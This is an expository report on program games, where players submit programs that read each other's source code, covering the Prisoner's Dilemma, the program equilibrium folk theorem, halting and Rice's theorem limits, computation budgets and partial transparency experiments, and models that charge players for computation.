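# Costly computation and time limits in games between programs that read each other's code

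## Background: programs that read each other, and what reading leaves unknown

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the players' payoffs. Some researchers call the subject open-source game theory. It draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. The programs may be software agents that trade on a network. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, apply the same idea to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it.

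Program games are interesting because a program can make its action depend on the text of the program it faces, which allows outcomes that players cannot sustain in an ordinary game. Reading the text is easy, but working out what it will do takes computation that may take a long time, use a lot of resources, or never end.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

Most work on program games uses the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff first.

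| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player gains by changing only their own. It gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

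A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In this game it is 1, because if the other player is certain to defect, the best reply is to defect, which gives 1. Any chance that the other player cooperates raises the payoff from the best reply above 1.

Now suppose the players submit programs, and let p(q) be the action that program p outputs after reading the source of program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1 receives the payoff that the table gives for the pair of actions p(q) and q(p). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

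*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states this definition with two conditions on the set of programs. The set must contain the programs that ignore their input and always play the same action, and every program in it must halt when it reads any other. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because the set includes the always-defect program, and no other submission earns more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Reading source code therefore adds equilibria to the game without removing this bad one. The halting condition postpones the question of what the rules should do with a program that never finishes.

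### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that changes the outcome cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Later authors call it CliqueBot.

Suppose both players submit it. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 instead submits any other text, the texts differ and player 2's program defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, and the same holds for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Player 2's program detects the change by comparing characters, which is quick and always ends, so it doesn't need to analyze what the new program does.

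To compare another program's text with its own, a program needs a copy of its own text, but it cannot quote itself in full because it would then have to be longer than itself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this problem with 37 lines of BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen repeat those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program checks the first half of the other text against its data, and the second half against the same data with the word DATA in front of each line. Logicians call this technique quining, and it works in any general-purpose programming language.

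Howard also imagined a tournament between five programs of this kind and five that always defect, in which each meets every other once. With the payoffs above, an exact-copy program scores 17, from four games at 3 and five at 1, and an always-defect program scores 9. (Howard's own payoffs, with 2 for mutual cooperation, give 13 against 9.)

The idea has more than one origin. R. P. McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard learned of only when the 1988 article was about to go to print. Howard took the setting from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that Binmore nevertheless considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Tennenholtz reached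 the same program from computer science in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved a much more general result.

That result is a folk theorem, meaning a theorem that players can sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than some punishment level. Tennenholtz shows that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the expected payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently and that give every player at least their minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, and so do some unequal outcomes. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, player 1 expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 3.5. Both exceed the minimax payoff of 1, so some pair of programs sustains this outcome in equilibrium. Players can't use the theorem to choose among the many equilibria.

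Exact comparison is also brittle. Howard noted that someone could insert a few extra spaces in one line of the program and alter the matching line of data. The altered program recognises itself but not the original, so the two defect against each other and earn 1 each, although they differ only in spacing. Translating the program into another programming language has the same effect. The players must therefore agree on the exact text before the game begins, even though they exchange source code.

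Several repairs exist. A program can carry a list of acceptable texts, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers of any two cooperating programs must then have anticipated each other. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nakayama used a fixed-point theorem from computability theory to construct programs that recognise similar programs as well as themselves. In each case, the programmers still decide beforehand which differences between texts to ignore.

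### Simulation, proof and the regress

A more flexible program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes two families of programs that attempt this.

A simulating program runs the opponent's program and chooses its own action based on the output. For instance, it might copy the opponent's action. This works immediately against an opponent that ignores its input.

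A proof-based program searches for a mathematical proof of a statement such as "this opponent cooperates with me", and cooperates only if it finds one. It usually works in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it can limit its search to proofs up to a fixed length. If the axioms prove only true statements, the program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

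Two programs that simulate each other may never finish running. Suppose A and B each run the opponent and copy its action. To choose an action, A starts a run of B reading A. In that run, B first starts a run of A reading B, which starts another run of B reading A, and so on. Each run waits for the next, so none produces an action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the programs' rules, but the computation reaches neither. Howard saw this regress and concluded that the rules of the game must limit time or program steps. Later authors found ways to write simulating programs that stop without such a rule, and proof-based programs can use a theorem from logic to avoid what looks like the same regress.

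### Why having the source is not knowing the behaviour

Computability theory shows that writing the two programs more carefully cannot completely remove the difficulty of the regress.

The halting problem asks for a method that takes any program and any input and decides correctly whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this. The usual proof, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, supposes that such a decider exists and uses it to build a troublesome second program. The second program takes a program's text and applies the decider to find out whether that program halts on its own text. It then does the opposite: it loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the decider cannot exist. (Alan Turing's paper of 1936 dealt with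 a slightly different question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever.)

The same argument applies to program games. Suppose a forecasting program always finishes and always correctly predicts what one program will play when it reads another. An opponent could contain a copy of the forecaster, run it on the opponent's own text, and play an action the forecaster did not predict. This opponent always halts, and the forecast about it is wrong, so no forecasting method can always finish and always be right. Direct simulation is never wrong, because it reports an action only after the simulated program has played it, but against some opponents it runs forever without reporting anything.

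Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that the undecidability of halting is one case of a general result. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general method can decide from a program's text whether the program has it. "Cooperates with this opponent" is such a property. For example, an opponent's code might first run some unrelated program M and cooperate once M has stopped. To decide whether this opponent ever cooperates, a player would have to decide whether M halts.

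If only programs that always halt are allowed, a player can find out what the opponent will do against a particular program by running the opponent on it. But the player cannot always work out how the opponent behaves in general, and Rice proved that the theorem holds even under this restriction. Consider an opponent that counts the characters in the text it reads, runs M for that many steps, and defects only if M has halted by then. This opponent always halts, but whether it ever defects depends on whether M halts.

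Even with full access to a program's source, a player may be unable to work out how the program will behave. The player has all the necessary data, because a deterministic program's text and input together determine its action. A short check can answer questions about the text alone, such as whether it equals another text or contains a given subroutine. But the questions that matter most to a player are about behaviour, and no general method is guaranteed to answer those.

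These theorems concern methods that must work for every program, however, and some programs can still be predicted. Rice observed that special methods will exist for particular functions, and a program consisting of the single instruction "defect" will clearly defect. Restricting the opponents can also make rational play possible. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players who choose by computable algorithms that are common knowledge can act rationally and reach a Nash equilibrium on a suitable class of solvable games, against opponents whose algorithms are themselves rational.

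### Uncomputable, out of budget, or not worth the price

A player who holds the opponent's source can fail to make use of it for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes no program can compute a player's best response, even when the opponent's strategy is computable. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found such strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and some other repeated games where later payoffs count for less. A faster computer would not help, so the player has to restrict the class of opponents or accept a response that is less than the best.

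In other cases the answer is computable, but the budget runs out first. The budget is the number of steps, seconds or proof symbols that a program may use before it must act. In a small example from Critch and colleagues, a program cooperates unless it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will defect. Suppose the opponent always defects. With k set to 10, the program finds no proof, because even this obvious fact takes more than ten characters to prove formally, so it cooperates and earns 0. With k set to a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof against the same opponent, defects and earns 1. Duclaux and colleagues stress that the lack of a short proof that the opponent defects does not prove that it cooperates.

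More computation helps in such a case, but no amount is enough against every opponent. Howard described a hierarchy of programs that simulate their opponents for a set number of steps, N. For any program in the hierarchy, another with a larger N can predict its moves, and no program can predict the moves of all the others.

Finally, a player may do better not to compute the answer, even when they could do so correctly and in time. Suppose that running the opponent's program once subtracts 2.5 from the player's payoff. A player who runs it and secures mutual cooperation ends up with 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while defecting without running it guarantees at least 1. The simulation costs more than the 2-point difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If it cost only 0.5, the player would end up with 2.5.

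## Working out what a limited budget reveals about the opponent

The opponent's source code identifies the opponent exactly, but a player with a limited budget has only partial information about its behaviour.

### What a player learns in t steps

Suppose a player's program simulates the opponent for up to t steps. If the opponent finishes in that time, the player learns the opponent's action. Otherwise, the player learns only that the opponent has not finished. The table applies this to four opponents.

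| Opponent | Budget of 100 steps | Budget of 1,000 steps | Budget of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after 10 steps | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Defects after 600 steps | not finished | defects | defects |
| Cooperates after 5,000 steps | not finished | not finished | cooperates |
| Never halts | not finished | not finished | not finished |

A larger budget reveals everything that a smaller one does, and sometimes more. But simulation can't show that the last opponent never halts, however large the budget, because a player who stops at 10,000 steps can't distinguish it from an opponent that cooperates after 10,001.

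Claude Shannon's information theory ignores limits on computation. The texts of two deterministic programs fix both actions, so by its measure a player who has the texts has no uncertainty left. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that allows for the player's limits. It considers only the prediction rules that the player can run within those limits. Each rule assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The player's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any of these rules achieves. The usable information in some data is the amount by which access to the data lowers this uncertainty.

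For example, suppose that half of the opponents that overrun the budget will eventually cooperate and half will defect, and that no rule the player can run within the budget predicts which. The player's best prediction gives each action a probability of one half, for an average log loss of one bit (in base 2). The player could have predicted equally well without reading the code. For these opponents, the code contains one bit of information about the action by Shannon's measure, but no usable information.

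Xu and colleagues compare this to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages, which contain the opponent's plans but are useless to someone who lacks the computing power to decrypt them. In Shannon's theory, processing data can never add information about something else. Processing can create usable information, however, as when someone decrypts a message or runs a program until it finishes.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, which turn a short number, the seed, into a long sequence. The output of a strong generator looks random to any observer with realistic computing power who lacks the seed. An opponent in a program game cannot keep its seed secret, as encryption does, because the seed is part of its source code. The player can run the same generator from the same seed, so only a lack of time can prevent it from predicting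 the result.

### Why a deadline provides no general shortcut

If the rules stop every program after T steps, a player can always find out whether an opponent cooperates before the deadline by running it for T steps, so the halting problem is no longer an obstacle. But T may be much larger than the player's own budget, so it matters whether the player could get the answer sooner by analysing the opponent's code.

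Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that no method can do this for every program. The proof adapts the argument behind the time hierarchy theorem (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965), which implies that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Pérez-Acle's theorem is about whether a program performs a forbidden operation within T steps, but the same argument applies to whether a program cooperates within T steps.

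Suppose a forecaster takes the text of any program and, within 1,000 steps, always correctly predicts whether the program will cooperate within a million steps. The opponent described earlier, here called the contrarian program, would make this forecaster wrong too, because it runs a copy of the forecaster on its own text and then does the opposite of the prediction.

Simulating a program takes more steps than running it. Even if each of the forecaster's steps takes ten steps to simulate, the contrarian program gets the forecast after about 10,000 steps, long before the deadline. It then makes the forecast false, so a forecaster this fast cannot always be right.

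A slow forecaster avoids the contradiction. If the forecaster takes about a million steps to judge the contrarian program, that program reaches its deadline while still waiting for the forecast. It doesn't cooperate in time, and the forecaster can correctly report this. But the forecaster has then done about as much work as running the program would take.

More exactly, let r be the number of steps that the forecaster takes on the contrarian program, and ℓ the length of the forecaster's input. On machines where simulation slows a program down by only a constant factor, Pérez-Acle shows that

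c(r + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where c and c₀ do not depend on T. The length ℓ grows only with the logarithm of T, so r must grow in proportion to T. Raising the deadline from a million steps to a billion makes the contrarian program about ten bits longer, but makes the forecaster do about a thousand times as much work.

The theorem applies to forecasters that must be right about every program. It does not limit how fast a forecaster can be on average, nor does it limit forecasters that may answer "don't know". Most opponents will not contain a copy of the player's forecaster, but in a program game an opponent can copy it from the player's source code.

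### Questions a player can answer cheaply

A player can still answer some questions about an opponent quickly. The quickest to answer is whether the opponent's text equals some other text. Checking a program of 10,000 characters takes at most 10,000 character comparisons, even if running it would take years. The check is quick because it ignores behaviour, but it therefore treats programs that behave identically as different if their text differs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) looks for cooperative programs that depend less on how the opponent is implemented.

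The opponent's programmer can also make the program easy to predict. A program that has no loops and calls no other program finishes after at most as many steps as it has instructions, so a player can simulate it with little computation. But a program this simple cannot simulate its opponent or search for proofs about it.

A third possibility is for the opponent's programmer to attach a proof, since finding a proof is much harder than checking one. In the simple search that Critch and colleagues use for illustration, a program goes through all strings of characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of length ten alone. If the opponent's programmer supplies the proof, the player's program has to check only one string. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, uses the same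 idea. An application gives the operating system code along with a proof that the code is safe, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code.

A program in a program game could carry such a proof in its comments. A player who reads the proof doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, because a correct checker accepts only valid proofs. But the programmer usually doesn't know which program the opponent will use, so they can't prove "this program cooperates with you". They have to prove something more general, such as that the program halts within 1,000 steps on every input, or that it cooperates with every program of a certain kind. In the second case, the player reading the proof must still show that their own program is of that kind.

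These methods are consistent with Pérez-Acle's theorem because each works only for some opponents. If an opponent is not a known text, is hard to run, and comes with no proof, the player may run out of budget without an answer.

### What a timeout suggests about the opponent

A timeout is evidence about the opponent. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay give a small example with all eight three-bit programs on a particular machine. Six eventually halt, at different times, and two never do, so someone who picks a program at random starts with a 6/8 chance that it halts.

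| Not finished by step | Programs still running | Of these, eventually halt | Chance of halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The longer a program has been running, the less likely it is to halt. But nobody can compute this likelihood for programs in general, because that requires knowing which programs never halt. Calude and Stay get around this by assuming a computable probability distribution over running times. They can then calculate how long to wait before the chance that the program will still halt falls below any given small threshold.

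In a game, this assumption is hard to justify without knowing who wrote the opponents. People write programs for a purpose and may make them slow deliberately, so a distribution that suits random bit strings may be badly wrong for their programs. A player needs to know how often different kinds of opponent overrun the budget.

Suppose that 60% of the opponents a player might meet are conditional cooperators that would cooperate with the player's program, and 40% are defectors. Simulation overruns the player's budget for 20% of the conditional cooperators and 60% of the defectors. Out of 100 opponents, the player can then expect:

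- 12 conditional cooperators that time out (20% of 60)
- 24 defectors that time out (60% of 40)
- 64 opponents that finish, whose actions the player learns.

If the simulation times out, the chance that the opponent is a conditional cooperator falls from 60% to 12/(12 + 24), or one third.

Whether a timeout raises or lowers the chance that the opponent is a conditional cooperator depends on which kind of opponent times out more often. If the two overrun rates are swapped, 36 conditional cooperators and 8 defectors time out, so the chance rises to 36/44, or about 82%. This could easily happen, because a program that always defects finishes at once, while one that examines its opponent first takes longer. If both kinds overrun equally often, the chance stays at 60%. The player's best action after a timeout depends on the payoffs as well as on this probability.

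### A model of partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues study games in which each program receives a belief about the opponent instead of the opponent's text. Players submit programs from a finite library, and a belief is a probability distribution over this library. A transparency map assigns a belief to each program in the library. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, p receives the belief τ₁(q) and q receives the belief τ₂(p). Each program outputs an action based on its belief, and the definition of a program equilibrium stays the same.

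If the map always gives certainty about the actual opponent, the game is the ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief for every opponent, the programs get no information about each other, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game (for example, the Prisoner's Dilemma).

Between these extremes, it matters whether players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes. A player has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program p they might submit, every belief μ their program might receive, and every action x. The library must contain a program r that

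- produces the same belief in the opponent's program as p does, and
- plays x when it receives μ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a player could replace a cooperating program with one that defects but looks the same to the opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomises over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. For the proof, suppose that p and q form an equilibrium in which player 1's program p plays a and player 2's program q plays b. By assumption, for any other action x, player 1 could submit a program r that plays x but looks the same as p to q. Then q would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play b. Since player 1 doesn't gain from this change, x is no better than a against b. Action a is therefore a best reply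 to b. By the same reasoning b is a best reply to a, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, suppose a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, and the players submit programs that always play a and b. Neither player can change the other's action by switching programs, so neither can gain.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection survives under these conditions. They are demanding because every group of programs that look alike to the opponent must contain at least one program for each action. With two actions, a library of eight programs can therefore have at most four groups. If the opponent can identify even one program with certainty, the theorem doesn't apply.

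Testing is a practical case in which deviations can go undetected. Suppose player 2's program observes only how player 1's program behaves on certain test inputs. Player 1 can then submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. As Duclaux and colleagues note, testing deters this only if the program cannot distinguish the tests from the actual game.

### Reading a budget as a transparency map

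Duclaux and colleagues take the transparency map as given, and imagine a designer who controls what each program may observe. They do not derive the map from a limit on computation, so treating a budget as a transparency map is an interpretation. On this interpretation, the player starts with probabilities for the programs in the library, simulates the opponent for t steps, and rules out every program that would have produced a different result. The updating example above does this with two kinds of opponent.

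Even so, the fit is imperfect, because a transparency map depends only on the opponent's program, while the result of a simulation also depends on which program the opponent is reading. The interpretation works only if the reading program stays fixed.

If the budget is too short for any simulation to finish, and the player uses no other information, all opponents look the same. Both players can then deviate undetectably, and the theorem rules out everything except mutual defection. With a larger budget, some simulations finish, and a player whose program cooperates within the budget cannot replace it with a defector without changing what the opponent sees. A player can still deviate undetectably by replacing a cooperator that times out with a defector that also times out.

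But players have other information, because their programs can read each other's text. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and their budgets are large enough to compare two texts but much too small to simulate anything. If player 1 switches to a slow defector, player 2's program finds that the texts differ and defects. The theorem doesn't apply because the deviation is detectable. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium despite the tiny budgets.

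Comparison works even better when the library is small and known in advance. If a library contains eight programs, a programmer could store the text of each one, together with the action it plays against the programmer's own program. Looking up the opponent in this list takes very little time and reveals its action exactly. To make opponents in such a library hard to predict, a short budget is not enough. Something must also prevent programs from seeing each other's full text, such as a rule that they can only send each other queries.

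### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues used a library of eight programs to test how transparency affects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff is one lower than in the table at the start of this report, which does not change the players' incentives.

| Program | Rule when it knows the opponent |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
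| TitForTatBot | Simulates the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its action |
| DBot | Simulates the opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite action |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
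| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a short proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a short proof that the opponent defects against it |

When a program receives a belief, it applies its rule to each opponent that has a nonzero probability in that belief. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called the caution level. For example, if the total is 0.7 and the caution level is 0.8, the program defects.

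The beliefs give more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent. In the behavioural maps, the distance between two programs is the number of opponents, out of eight, against which they act differently. DefectBot and OBot act differently only against CooperateBot, so the distance between them is 1, while the distance between DefectBot and CooperateBot is 8. In the syntactic maps, the distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

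The experimenters could make either kind of map more or less precise. They measured how much a map revealed by its transparency level, the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the map removes. The level ranges from 0, where the signal contains no information, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits. A level of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty with three equally likely programs.

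For each caution level, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a certain transparency level and remained one at every higher level:

| Caution level | Lowest level with full cooperation, behavioural maps | Lowest level with full cooperation, syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

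With behavioural maps, full cooperation was possible at none of the six caution levels when transparency was 0.1, at two when it was 0.3, at four when it was 0.5, and at five when it was 0.7. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. Cooperation required less transparency with syntactic maps than with behavioural maps at caution levels up to 0.7, but more at 0.8 and 0.9. Two maps with the same transparency can make different pairs of programs hard to tell apart, so transparency alone doesn't determine whether programs cooperate.

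Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population reached full cooperation when transparency was at or above the value in the table, and populations almost always ended in mutual defection when it was lower.

The exceptions occurred with behavioural maps in three narrow ranges of transparency: 0.03 at a caution level of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at 0.9. In these ranges the populations never settled but cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about 20% of encounters on average. A small increase in transparency could therefore reduce cooperation by moving a population out of one of these ranges.

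The single-threshold pattern also depends on an assumption about proof lengths. The outcomes of DupocBot against DBot and EBot depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and the results above assume that DupocBot fails to find the proofs it needs in those two cases. If it finds them, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium in some ranges of low transparency, then disappears and returns as transparency rises.

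In the behavioural maps, every belief gives its largest probability to the actual opponent, because no two of the eight programs behave identically. A program that chose the most probable opponent could identify the actual one at any transparency level above zero, so the theorem on undetectable deviations does not explain why cooperation fails at low transparency in this experiment. Each of the eight programs only compares a total with its caution level. The thresholds therefore depend on how the programs use their information as well as on how much they receive, and could differ in a library with other programs.

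## Choosing how to charge for computation

A fixed budget is one way to represent limited computation in a game, but it gives a player no reason to use fewer steps than the limit allows. In practice, computation often uses electricity, rented machines or time from the first step. Game theorists have therefore tried three rules: a hard limit, a cost subtracted from the payoff, and a discount for every step.

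### A limit, a cost or a discount

Under a hard limit, players can choose only strategies that a small enough machine can carry out, but the computation itself doesn't reduce their payoffs. Abraham Neyman took this approach in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His machines are finite automata with a limited number of states. An automaton's current state determines its action, and the opponent's action then determines its next state.

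Neyman studied a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat for a known number of rounds. If there is no limit on how many states a player's strategy can use, both players defect in every round in every equilibrium. Both defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. A limit can make cooperation possible. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that, for any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds T, if both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

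A limit of T^k states can be far more than a player needs to count the rounds. In the equilibria, the players therefore act at random for a while and remember what happened, which takes up states they could have used to count. If the limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds at a fast enough rate, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as in the unlimited game, so only mutual defection remains.

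*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) charges players for the states in their automata instead of limiting the number of states. Players repeat the game forever and, in every round, pay a fee for each state their automaton has, whether or not it uses that state. The fee is so small that players consider it only when two automata earn the same average payoff.

Even this tiny fee makes mutual cooperation impossible to sustain. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action, so it needs a cooperating state and a defecting state. When two tit-for-tat automata meet, neither ever enters its defecting state, so each player can remove that state, earn the same payoff and save the fee. But a player without that state can't punish defection, so the other player no longer has a reason to cooperate.

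The players can still take turns exploiting each other. In Rubinstein's version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. Taking turns gives each player an average of 1. An automaton whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the other cooperates, so it can punish a refusal without an extra state. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, found that charging for states strongly restricts the equilibria of repeated games in general.

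Under the third rule, discounted computation time, each step a program takes multiplies its player's payoff by a factor slightly below one. The table compares the three rules for a player who earns 3 for finishing a computation and 0 for missing the time limit.

| Steps taken | Limit of 100 steps | Cost of 0.01 per step | Factor of 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
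| 101 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| 400 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.05 |

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, object mainly to the sudden drop at 101 steps. In a game they discuss, Alice chooses a number and Bob wins by finding its prime factors. If Bob has 100 seconds and needs 101, a hard limit makes him lose, although one more second should hardly matter to him. They also prefer a model in which players stop computing because it is in their own interest, not because of a limit imposed from outside.

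A discount can also represent the speed of a player's computer. Suppose two players' payoffs halve every second, but one player's computer performs a million steps per second and the other's performs a trillion. The discount per step is then roughly 10⁻⁶ for the slower computer and 10⁻¹² for the faster one. Fortnow and Santhanam studied what happens as both discounts approach zero, with Bob's speed growing as a fixed power of Alice's. Roughly, they proved that Alice can win in equilibrium if factoring is hard on average, and cannot if it is easy.

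Discounting works badly with negative payoffs, because a player who expects a loss can shrink it by computing for longer. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore allow only payoffs of zero or more. The effect of discounting also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Lowering every payoff by 1 doesn't change the players' incentives in an ordinary game, but a 1% discount takes 0.03 from a payoff of 3 and only 0.02 from a payoff of 2. Subtracting a cost for computation from the payoff avoids both problems.

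A hard limit suits a game with a real deadline, or a question about what machines of a given size can achieve. A subtracted cost suits computation that has a price in the same units as the payoffs, such as rented computer time. A discount suits games where delay makes the result less valuable, or a question about how play changes as computers get faster.

### The machine game

Halpern and Pass, in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe a general model in which players choose Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs. A machine game consists of:

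- players numbered 1 to m
- a set of machines from which the players choose
- a type tᵢ for each player i, which is that player's private information, and a known probability distribution over everyone's types
- a complexity function Cᵢ for each player, which assigns a whole number to every machine and input
- a utility function uᵢ(t, a, c) for each player, which depends on all the players' types t, actions a and complexities c.

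Each player i first chooses a machine Mᵢ. Chance then draws the types, and each machine reads its own player's type, together with a string of random bits rᵢ if it tosses coins. Its output is the action aᵢ = Mᵢ(tᵢ; rᵢ), and its complexity is cᵢ = Cᵢ(Mᵢ, tᵢ; rᵢ). A special action stands for the output of a machine that never halts. Player i's expected utility is

Uᵢ(M₁, …, Mₘ) = E[uᵢ(t, a, c)],

where the average is over the types and the coin tosses. The machines form a Nash equilibrium if no player i can raise Uᵢ by choosing another machine from the set while the others keep theirs.

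Complexity can represent running time, memory, the number of states, or the difficulty of finding the machine. It depends on the input as well as the machine, so a program can have low complexity on easy inputs and high complexity on hard ones. A player's utility can also depend on how long the other machines take. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, give the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks longer is more likely to be right but may buzz in too late.

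All three charging rules fit this model. For a subtracted cost, utility is the ordinary payoff minus a price times cᵢ. For a discount, it is the ordinary payoff times δ^cᵢ, where δ is the discount factor per step. For a hard limit, either the set of machines excludes those that exceed it, or the complexity function gives them a prohibitively large cost. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) uses such a deadline in one example. A machine that finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million) incurs no penalty, and a slower one incurs a penalty of 10, which equals the payoff for a right answer.

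### When it is rational not to compute

Halpern and Pass illustrate the model with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or abstain. A right answer pays 2, a wrong answer pays −1,000, and abstaining pays 1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is.

Now suppose a reliable test reduces the player's payoff by c. The player gets 2 − c by testing, which is better than abstaining only if c is less than 1. For long enough numbers, c exceeds 1 and the player should abstain.

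A player does poorly by guessing instead of computing the answer. Roughly 2.9% of odd numbers with about 100 binary digits are prime, so a player who always answers "not prime" is right about 97% of the time. That player still earns about −27 on average, because the penalty for a wrong answer is so large. Even with no charge for computation, a guess would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to beat abstaining.

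An imperfect test can be worthwhile. If it gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 times, the errors reduce the expected payoff by about 0.1, so the player should use the test if it costs less than about 0.9. Halpern and colleagues suggest another compromise, running a quick method and abstaining if it produces no answer in a short time. Suppose such a method costs 0.3, classifies 80% of the numbers correctly, and leaves the player to abstain on the rest. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = 1.5, compared with 1 for always abstaining.

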